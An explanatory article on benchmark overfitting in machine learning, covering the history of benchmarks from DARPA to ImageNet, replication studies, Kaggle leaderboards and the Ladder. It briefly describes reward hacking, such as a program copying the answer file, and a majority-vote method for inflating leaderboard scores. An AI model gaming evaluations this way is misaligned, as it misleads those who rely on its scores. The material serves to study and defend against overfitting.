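# Benchmark Overfitting in Machine Learning and the Turn to Open-Ended Discovery

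## How benchmarks came to direct machine learning research

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Since the late 1980s, most people in the field have argued for a new method by showing that it scores higher than older ones, often on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. Benchmark overfitting, which honest trial and error can cause as easily as cheating can, is the gap that opens when scores on a particular test rise faster than the underlying ability.

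Dissatisfaction with benchmarks has also led to an alternative proposal, which is to judge research by whether it is new and whether it holds up. This proposal matters more now that AI systems do their own research. It is meant for open-ended discovery, which is research where nobody fixes the result or a complete scoring rule in advance.

### What a score estimates

Suppose someone has 1,000 photographs of mushrooms, each labelled "edible" or "poisonous", and wants a program that can sort new photographs. The builder usually shuffles the photographs and splits them into three sets. The program learns from 600 of them, the training set, by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. A large enough program can memorise 600 labels, so a good result on the training set is weak evidence that it can sort new photographs. The builder therefore trains several candidate models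 with different settings, tries each on another 200 photographs, the validation set, and keeps the best one. The builder uses the last 200 photographs, the test set, only after choosing a model. If that model gets 170 of them right, it scores 85%.

Nobody much cares about those 200 mushrooms. The score is interesting as an estimate of how the model would do on photographs it has yet to meet, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when the estimate is a good one. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for a photograph, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\ell$ for the scoring rule, which here charges 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The model's empirical error on the test set $D$ is its average charge:

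$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

For the mushroom model that comes to 0.15. What the builder wants to know is the expected error, the average charge over the whole population of photographs from which the test set came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell\left(f(X), Y\right)\right]$$

Empirical error is a reasonable estimate of expected error when the test data are independent of the model, the examples are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them. With 200 photographs, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between 80% and 90%.

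Repeated use of the test set breaks the first condition. Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of exactly 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their scores on the same 200 photographs will vary by chance, and the best score will on average be just under 90%. With a thousand such models, it would be about 93%. The winner's true accuracy is still 85%; it scored higher because it happened to suit those photographs. The score can become even more misleading if the builder studies each result before designing the next model, because the design then begins to fit the quirks of the test set. The validation set exists so that the builder can make these repeated comparisons on it and save the test set for a single measurement at the end.

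Textbooks have warned against misusing test data for half a century. Duda and Hart wrote in 1973 of "training on the testing data", and Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman later told readers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis was over. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces both warnings and observes that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) reduces the field's actual practice to one trick, in which researchers split the data, do anything they like with the training set, and compete to rank highest on the test set.

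### From mailed datasets to DARPA's speech tests

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, with some activity in the 1960s and little in the 1970s. Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters outlined many of the principles that later benchmarks followed, and he shared his data with other researchers by post. Most early work had no such shared data, and there was no agreed way to tell whose approach was better. Frank Rosenblatt tested the perceptron, an early neural network, on variants of two artificial shapes, the letters E and X, while other laboratories demonstrated their programs on puzzles and simulated toy blocks.

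The pressure to change came from people who controlled research funding. *Fred Jelinek*, Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, starts the story with John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research, and his scathing 1969 letter did even more damage to speech recognition. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment".

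Jelinek's group at IBM, from 1972 on, found a way to make it an experiment. They compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, with a metric that a computer could calculate. In the mid-1980s the idea reached the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Liberman credits the program manager Charles Wayne with adopting it there in 1986. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research built on 45 interviews, archives and publication counts, give the original proposal to another manager, Allen Sears, in 1985, and have Wayne organise the first contest in 1987. (A contributor's note from AAAI, the main American association for AI research, has Wayne serving as a DARPA program manager only from 1988, so the exact dates are shaky.)

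Two teams entered that first contest, which scored systems on how many words they transcribed correctly. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a program that used hand-written rules. The firm BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed this method as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model won easily.

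This arrangement became known as the common task framework, a name that Freiesleben and Zezulka trace to Liberman and the statistician David Donoho. It needs public training data, competitors working on the same prediction problem, and a neutral referee who automatically scores every entry on data the competitors cannot see. At DARPA, the referee was the government standards body now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its first big shared speech collection, TIMIT, was released as a prototype CD-ROM in December 1988 and contained 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers, divided into training and test sets.

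Researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel like small children back at school. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Church calls this habit hill climbing, which means making a change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating.

### Did the tests cost the field its funding?

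Accounts disagree about how the DARPA tests affected research funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the poor showing of state-of-the-art AI in 1987 "helped to usher in an AI winter", and that interest waned and funding dried up for 25 years. But the history that the article links to at this point, by Koch and Peterson, says the winter began before DARPA tried benchmarks. They write that funding dried up because expert systems, programs made of hand-coded if-then rules, had failed to live up to enormous promises and were being undercut by cheap personal computers.

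Liberman goes further, arguing that the tests offered proof of gradual progress, which justified stable funding for speech and language technology over several decades. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, agree that Wayne restarted funding by emphasising evaluation, and doubt that any other kind of program could have found money in America at the time. These accounts are not independent, since Liberman took part in the DARPA programs and supplied Koch and Peterson with a history of speech recognition. Still, DARPA's investment in language technology continued after the first contests and spread to text retrieval, summarisation and translation, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-year drought. The tests restored funding for speech and language work, but they probably hurt the standing of the rule-based approach, which was already in trouble.

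### ImageNet and the language tests

The practice spread beyond DARPA. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online for anyone to download. The resulting UCI repository helped establish what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the dataset-as-benchmark paradigm. MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, followed in the 1990s. One of its creators, Yann LeCun, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. In February 1999, the error rates listed there ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Current methods classify about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and MNIST is now saturated, meaning that top systems score too close together, or too near the maximum, for the test to distinguish them.

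Companies also ran benchmark competitions. Between 2006 and 2009, the Netflix Prize drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams competing for one million dollars by predicting film ratings. To guard against overfitting, Netflix split about three million secret ratings in half, ran the public leaderboard on one half and decided the winner on the other.

The ImageNet contest did the most to set the field's direction. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that about 49,000 online workers sorted into categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers held a yearly competition, best known for a task with 1,000 of those categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it was far larger. Because it ran on graphics cards, it could have 60 million adjustable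 parameters, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that three leading neural network researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, later identified the result as the catalyst of the revolution in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says he thinks neural networks carried so much stigma that the community might have needed many more years to accept them without a striking win on a test that everybody understood.

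Researchers began testing language models with benchmarks that combined scores on many tasks into one number. GLUE, from 2018, averaged scores on nine English tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Systems passed its estimate of human performance within about a year, and a harder set of tasks, SuperGLUE, replaced it. MMLU, from 2020, asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that include law, history and elementary mathematics.

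ImageNet entrants trained their models on the same images, so a higher score pointed to a better method. MMLU scores also reflect differences in training data, because developers of large language models each gather their own text, much of it from the web. That text may include the questions from a public test, so outsiders have to trust that the independence condition holds.

### The case for benchmarks and the case against

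The simplest argument for benchmarks is that a shared test makes models easy to compare. In many sciences, a second group checks a claim by collecting its own data following a published procedure. *Datasets* argues that this would be hopeless for ranking models, since every model scored lower on even a painstaking re-creation of ImageNet's test set, though the order of the models largely held. With a shared test set, anyone can rerun a comparison, including people without a university post.

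Shared tests also make it harder for researchers to invent or hand-pick data that flatters their methods. Leaderboards can also draw attention to good ideas that have been neglected. Researchers had proposed matrix factorisation, a way to predict ratings from a few hidden traits of viewers and films, for film recommendation as early as 1998, but its advantage over the standard approach became clear only on the Netflix leaderboard. *Datasets* describes many results that nobody could reproduce in other fields that adopted machine learning without the benchmark routine. Often, information about the answers had leaked into the data that the models learned from. *Datasets* judges that benchmarks could have prevented most of these failures.

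The same chapter describes the limits of this discipline. Researchers seldom run the statistical tests that would tell a real improvement from noise, and Bouthillier and colleagues argued in 2021 that many claimed records in vision and language do not pass such tests. Choosing different tasks can also produce a different winner, which Dehghani and colleagues named the "benchmark lottery" in the same year.

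A deeper objection is that research narrows to what the tests reward. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop and is very productive but lacks variety. They contrast two ways a science can evaluate its work. In organic evaluation, researchers slowly weigh many qualities through peer review and citation, including novelty, robustness and explanatory value. Formal evaluation scores one or two qualities and gives a quick, clear answer. Benchmarks made predictive accuracy the quality that counted, and once top venues expected a record score, the safest career move was to slightly improve the model that held the current record. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those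 plots.

As evidence, they counted papers on five families of methods among 90,000 publications from 14 AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other families stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field fell.

The counts fit the monoculture story, but they would look much the same if neural networks were simply better and researchers had noticed. The chronology is also a problem for the story, because benchmarks had been spreading for some 25 years before 2012, and during that time decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular for a while. Koch and Peterson answer that scarce data and slow computers had kept these families about equally accurate, so researchers could still choose between them on other merits, until graphics cards and huge datasets let neural networks gain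 accuracy through scale. The abstract of a later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy that large networks were good at, and the opacity of those networks made any other kind of evaluation harder. That seems about right, and it is a weaker claim than that benchmarks alone narrowed the field. Koch and Peterson hold that nobody can say whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge, and they credit this one with dramatic progress.

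Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster tracked which datasets researchers used in different areas of machine learning, in a 2021 study that Koch discusses in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). Using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, they found that research was concentrating on fewer datasets over time. Companies and elite universities had produced most of the widely used benchmarks. A quirk in one popular dataset, or its maker's commercial interests, can therefore influence a lot of research.

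### Goodhart's law and five ways a score can mislead

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Before people compete on a test, a high score mostly reflects the ability in question, because few people have looked for another way to get one. Competition rewards every way of getting a high score, including ways unrelated to the ability. Hardt takes the law as a warning against everyday practice in machine learning, but calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the textbook they should have failed and they did not.

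At least five separate things can go wrong:

- Adaptive overfitting inflates a score when earlier results on the same test have guided later choices, as when the mushroom builder keeps every change that happens to suit the 200 test photographs.
- With selective reporting, a developer tries many models or many runs and publishes only the best.
- Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, so that the model can recall what it should have had to work out (SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that leaked into training data, is a prominent case).
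- Reward hacking raises a score by a route that does not serve the purpose of the score, for instance when a program finds the file of correct answers and copies it.
- A test has poor construct validity if it fails to measure the ability that people take it to measure, however honestly they run it.

New questions of the same kind, written after the model was finished, will expose adaptive overfitting and contamination, but they do nothing for construct validity. Of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), so even a score free of overfitting and contamination measures an unusual version of "recognising images". Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their treatment of this problem from psychological testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs beyond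 the score, look for evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Their example is a contest to predict events in young people's lives, in which every model did badly and researchers began to ask whether such events are unpredictable in principle. The results could not establish this, because a small sample, or a few important facts that nobody had recorded, would have produced the same poor scores.

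### Novelty and soundness

Some critics want to judge research by a different criterion instead of repairing the tests. *Position* (2026) argues that the unit of scientific value in machine learning should be the idea, backed by experiments designed around it, and that a marginal gain on a leaderboard is a poor substitute. For research that AI systems produce, the alternative criteria are usually novelty and soundness. A result is novel if it is not already known in the literature, and sound if the methods and evidence, or the proof, support the conclusion. A result can meet only one of these criteria. For example, a surprising claim that rests on a contaminated test may be novel but unsound.

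Checking that a result is new and sound takes far more work than running a scoring script. A literature search can miss an earlier paper that used different words, and checking soundness usually requires someone who understands the methods. Until the late 1980s, AI research had no common test and relied on similar expert judgment. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, program managers often lacked the technical knowledge to assess the projects they funded. Grantees kept a code of silence about one another's failings, so the managers watched the audience at presentations for nervousness and sweat.

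## ImageNet's test set rebuilt to check for overfitting

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, and nobody knew how much of the improvement was adaptive overfitting. New photographs could help settle this, since no existing model could have adapted to them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. CIFAR-10 seemed more likely to have been overfitted, because its small size lets many more research groups experiment on it.

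### Repeating the collection

A new test is informative only if its photographs resemble the old ones, so the team went back to the original sources. They took the new CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails sorted by keyword, and the new ImageNet images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. On Flickr they used photographs uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, because things like cars and mobile phones had since changed in appearance. They also matched the mix of search terms within each class.

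Many images returned by a keyword search do not show the intended object, so people have to sort them. CIFAR-10's makers had paid students to do this, and two graduate students on the new team did it for the new version. ImageNet's makers had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Recht and colleagues also used it, showing each grid of 48 photographs to at least ten workers and asking them to pick out the ones that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object.

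Each grid also contained some original ImageNet photographs, which let the team estimate selection frequencies for the old test and choose ten new photographs per class to match. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new ones would too. The finished tests had 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. (The ImageNet version imitates what the contest organisers called the validation set, because most papers used that set as their test.)

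Every model did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

### Three gaps

Write $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, $D$ and $D'$ for the populations of photographs they come from, and $L$ for a model's error rate. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts, arranged here so that a fall in accuracy counts as positive:

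$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap measures adaptive overfitting, or how much better a model does on the old test photographs than on the population they were drawn from. The distribution gap is how much harder the new population is. The generalization gap is the effect of chance in drawing the new photographs. With 10,000 photographs, chance changes a score by more than one point less than 5% of the time, so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

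Nobody can separate the other two gaps for a single model, because measuring $L_D$ would require more photographs from exactly the original population. The team therefore compared models of different ages. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If overfitting had produced their gains, they should lose more accuracy than the early models on the new photographs. On a graph of new accuracy against old accuracy, the points would level off and the slope would drop below 1.

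The slopes were about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. PNASNet, the top ImageNet model in the study, fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, built up over six years of work, was therefore 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. If a third of that lead had come from overfitting, it should have shrunk to about 18 points.

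The models' ranking hardly changed either. AlexNet ranked 64th on both tests. PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet, a close relative, rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new photographs, so their change in order matters little.

That leaves the distribution gap as the most likely explanation, and the team showed that a change in how photographs are selected can make it that large. They built two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only how they used the workers' choices. On the photographs that workers picked most often, with an average selection frequency of 0.93, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower when the average frequency was 0.85, and 11.8 points lower on the matched test, where it was 0.73. All three tests contain correctly labelled pictures. The 14-point spread in scores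 is about as large as the difference between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it.

Recht and colleagues concede that their method would miss overfitting that costs every model the same amount. A slope above 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because harder photographs can produce one without any help. The team's own simplified model shows how. Give each photograph a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and let the chance of a right answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

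$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Raising $\mu$ lowers every score but keeps the classifiers in the same order, and a classifier well above 50% loses fewer points than one near 50%. Suppose the new photographs are harder by just enough to explain AlexNet's drop, and $\sigma$ stays the same. The formula then predicts about 73.7% for PNASNet, 1.5 points above its actual score. A wider spread of difficulty in the new photographs would explain the shortfall, and so would a little overfitting.

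### A bias in the replacement photographs

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching step had made the new ImageNet test harder. They explain the mistake with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the pile B coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as those in pile A, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

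Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr candidates varied in quality. If seven out of ten workers select a Flickr photograph, that count is probably too high, because most of the pool is worse than that. For an ImageNet photograph, the same count is more likely too low. Matching the two by votes therefore fills the new test set with photographs that are harder than their vote counts suggest.

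Engstrom and colleagues checked this by showing each photograph to 40 new workers. In the first study, the new photographs had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones, 73% against 71%. In the second measurement, the old photographs had the higher average, 85.2% against 80.7%. The team also repeated the matching using five of the original workers' votes per photograph instead of ten. Using fewer votes adds noise, which should increase the bias, and the drop in accuracy did grow, from 12 points to 14.

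They then estimated the true selection frequencies and reweighted the new test to match the old one properly. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

This correction strengthens the case against overfitting by explaining most of the drop another way. But it also weakens the case by lowering the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), so there is no longer clear evidence that later models do relatively better on new photographs. A slope near 1 still counts against overfitting that built up over the years. Even at 0.92, the bottom of that range, only about 2 of the 26.4 points gained between AlexNet and PNASNet would not carry over to the new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining 3.6-point drop came from overfitting shared by all the models, some other difference between the photographs, or bias that the correction missed because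 some workers are pickier than others.

### 120 competitions on Kaggle

A cleaner experiment would draw both test sets at random from the same dataset, which removes the distribution gap. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, does this routinely. As in the Netflix Prize, a public part of the test set determines the leaderboard scores and a private part decides the winner. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which examples are in which part. The difference between their public and private scores is therefore a fairly direct estimate of the adaptivity gap.

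Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private accuracy rose together and were nearly equal. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, showed little sign of overfitting even among the top tenth. In a contest for the insurer Allstate, the top tenth had public scores inflated by about one point. In a speech recognition contest, private scores were higher than public ones by about the same amount.

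Five of the 34 had larger gaps, and each had something odd about its data:

- A contest to identify the surface under a robot had not split its data at random, as its organisers confirmed.
- One on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people.
- One had a public test set of 90 examples.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues set these aside as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best entries, where overfitting should be worst. This is reasonable, but it limits the reassuring result to large test sets, since small ones are easier to overfit, as they acknowledge. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples.

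They also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. In many contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top entries. Some overfitting probably occurred, but the test sets were large enough for this calculation to detect even a tiny effect. The other 86 competitions used different scoring rules and had similar results, though they could not calculate error bars from the available data.

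Competitors can still overfit if they deliberately tune to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on the Higgs boson with nearly 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. This seems unusual, because *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of the site, finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

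### ImageNot

Researchers may also have overfitted in a broader sense, by inventing network designs that suit ImageNet and little else. New test photographs cannot show whether they did, so Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it. It kept ImageNet's number of classes, 1,000, with 1,000 pictures in each. They excluded every class that appears in ImageNet and drew the pictures from LAION-5B, which holds more than five billion images and captions from the web. A language model chose the pictures by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes. No person checked the labels, and many are wrong.

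They then took nine milestone ImageNet designs, from AlexNet to recent ones such as ConvNeXt, and trained each from scratch on the new data. They fixed the number of tuning runs per model in advance, because an experimenter who knows the expected ranking could easily keep tuning until it appears. They widened the search only if a model failed to train at all.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were far lower, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the relative gains matched, with the best design scoring about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets.

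Nine models can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so the match is not a coincidence, although some models next to each other in the ranking were so close that luck must have helped with those pairs. The designs were also famous, and each had marked a notable shift, which makes them easier to rank than nine minor variations would be. An earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, which Salaudeen and Hardt discuss, found that rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older datasets, even though accuracy on those datasets was strongly correlated with accuracy on ImageNet.

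### Why rankings survive better than scores

Hardt concludes from these results that, in general, model rankings replicate but accuracy figures do not. On this view, a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models. For example, AlexNet's accuracy of 56.5% was specific to one set of photographs, but PNASNet still outperforms AlexNet on new ones.

Part of the reason is that accuracy depends on how people chose the pictures. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) recreated ImageNet by searching captions alone, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the result. ImageNet's makers had people look at each picture before accepting it, which favours stereotypical views of an object. Searching captions alone skips that check, so more atypical pictures get in. Such choices make a test easier or harder for all models, so their ranking can stay the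 same.

ImageNet rankings are most reliable when the models' scores are far apart. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared scores on ImageNet's original labels with scores on a corrected set. The two scores were closely correlated among the weaker half of the models but less so among the stronger ones, and several models agreed with the corrected labels better than the original labels did. Leaderboard records usually depend on small differences between the top models, where rankings are least reliable.

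Hardt thinks that even this degree of stability fails for language models. One reason is that developers train them on different text, so a weaker model may score higher because it saw more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice on the task before scoring it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two tests of mathematical problem solving, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked models differently at first but much more similarly after such practice. However, the adjusted ranking compares models after this preparation, and most users use a model without it.

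Another reason is that tests of language models usually combine many tasks into one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can always meet three modest conditions: no single voter dictates the result, the result ranks A above B if every voter does, and the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.

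Benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat one another violate the last demand. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a fourth model, D, joins three others:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Suppose a model earns a win each time it ranks above another model on a task. Across nine tasks with three models, A and B tie at 10 wins each and C has 7. When a fourth model, D, is added, it ranks below B on all nine tasks but below A on only six. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every task.

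Benchmarks that average scores avoid this problem but have a similar one. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones preserves the order of the models on that task but shrinks the differences between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average. Zhang and Hardt tried both kinds of change on 18 existing benchmarks. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change. They reported the largest changes they could find, and an ordinary leaderboard update would usually have a smaller effect. Arrow's theorem also allows some rules to be better than others. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites work in which classical voting rules gave more robust rankings than simple averages. But when model rankings differ between tasks, somebody has to decide how much each task matters, and the overall ranking will partly reflect that decision.

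Hardt's last worry is that people are running out of ways to grade models that know more than they do. Developers have begun to use language models as judges, but these models favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

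## AI agents that reuse one validation set hundreds of times

ImageNet remained a useful benchmark through almost ten years of reuse, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting on most of the Kaggle leaderboards they checked. But people chose all of those models, at human speed. Research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments with little human direction, can try hundreds of ideas against a single validation set before anyone looks at the results. Statisticians can calculate how much overfitting this could cause in the worst case, and recent experiments suggest that the actual amount is usually much smaller.

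### The worst case

Suppose a researcher fixes $k$ models before seeing any results, then scores them all on the same $n$ test items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard limit on the chance that at least one of the scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\{\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. The factor $k$ comes from adding up each model's separate chance of a bad score. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the error bound:

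$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test items and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on $k$ only through its logarithm. But the bound holds only if nobody uses the scores to decide what to test next.

Blum and Hardt show what can happen when somebody does. Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject. The competitor submits 400 answer sheets filled in by coin toss and sees the score of each. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the competitor reverses every answer on it, which puts it above half. The final entry answers each question by majority vote of the 400 sheets, with a coin toss to settle ties. (Blum and Hardt throw the low-scoring sheets away, which makes the trick slightly weaker.)

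A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of half a point, and on average it lands about 0.8 standard deviations from 50%. After the reversals, the sheets therefore average 50.4%. On any one question, the right answer gets about 201.6 of the 400 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It needs more than 200 to win, and 200 is 0.16 standard deviations below the average, so it wins about 56% of the time. In general, with $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal curve,

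$$\text{accuracy on the reused test} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

The final entry scores 50% on fresh questions, because coin tosses contain no information about the answers. Its validation score is therefore inflated by 6 points, nearly three times what the bound would allow for 401 models fixed in advance. With 10,000 answer sheets, the same method would score 79% on the reused validation set.

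Rounding the published scores hardly helps, since the attack works even when they are off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one point here. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst possible inflation is smaller when a test has many classes, as ImageNet does, than when it has two. Many people use a milder form of the attack when they keep the models that scored well and combine their predictions, though no serious competitor submits coin tosses.

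### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reveals less information to competitors. If a submission's error is lower than the competitor's best so far by more than a set margin $\eta$, the leaderboard publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the competitor learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

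Answer sheets filled in by coin toss are of little use against this scheme. A sheet reveals new information only if it beats every earlier one, and on average six or seven of 400 random sheets do so, even when any improvement counts, however small.

The proof works by counting the final entries a competitor could end up with. In the majority-vote attack, the final entry depends on whether each of the 400 sheets scored above or below half. Once the coin tosses are fixed, there are $2^{400}$ possible final entries, and someone could in principle list them all before seeing the test. The ordinary bound therefore applies to that list, and with $k = 2^{400}$ it is about 12 points, well above the 6 that the attack achieves.

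The Ladder makes the list much shorter. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the best error can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. The times of those improvements and the new scores are enough to reconstruct all the feedback the competitor received. After $t$ submissions, recording them takes at most $(1/\eta + 2)\log_2(4t/\eta)$ bits. A larger $\eta$ reveals less but makes the published score less precise. With the best choice of $\eta$, the leaderboard's error after $k$ submissions scored on $n$ examples is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows very slowly with $k$. The majority-vote attack can give an ordinary leaderboard an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

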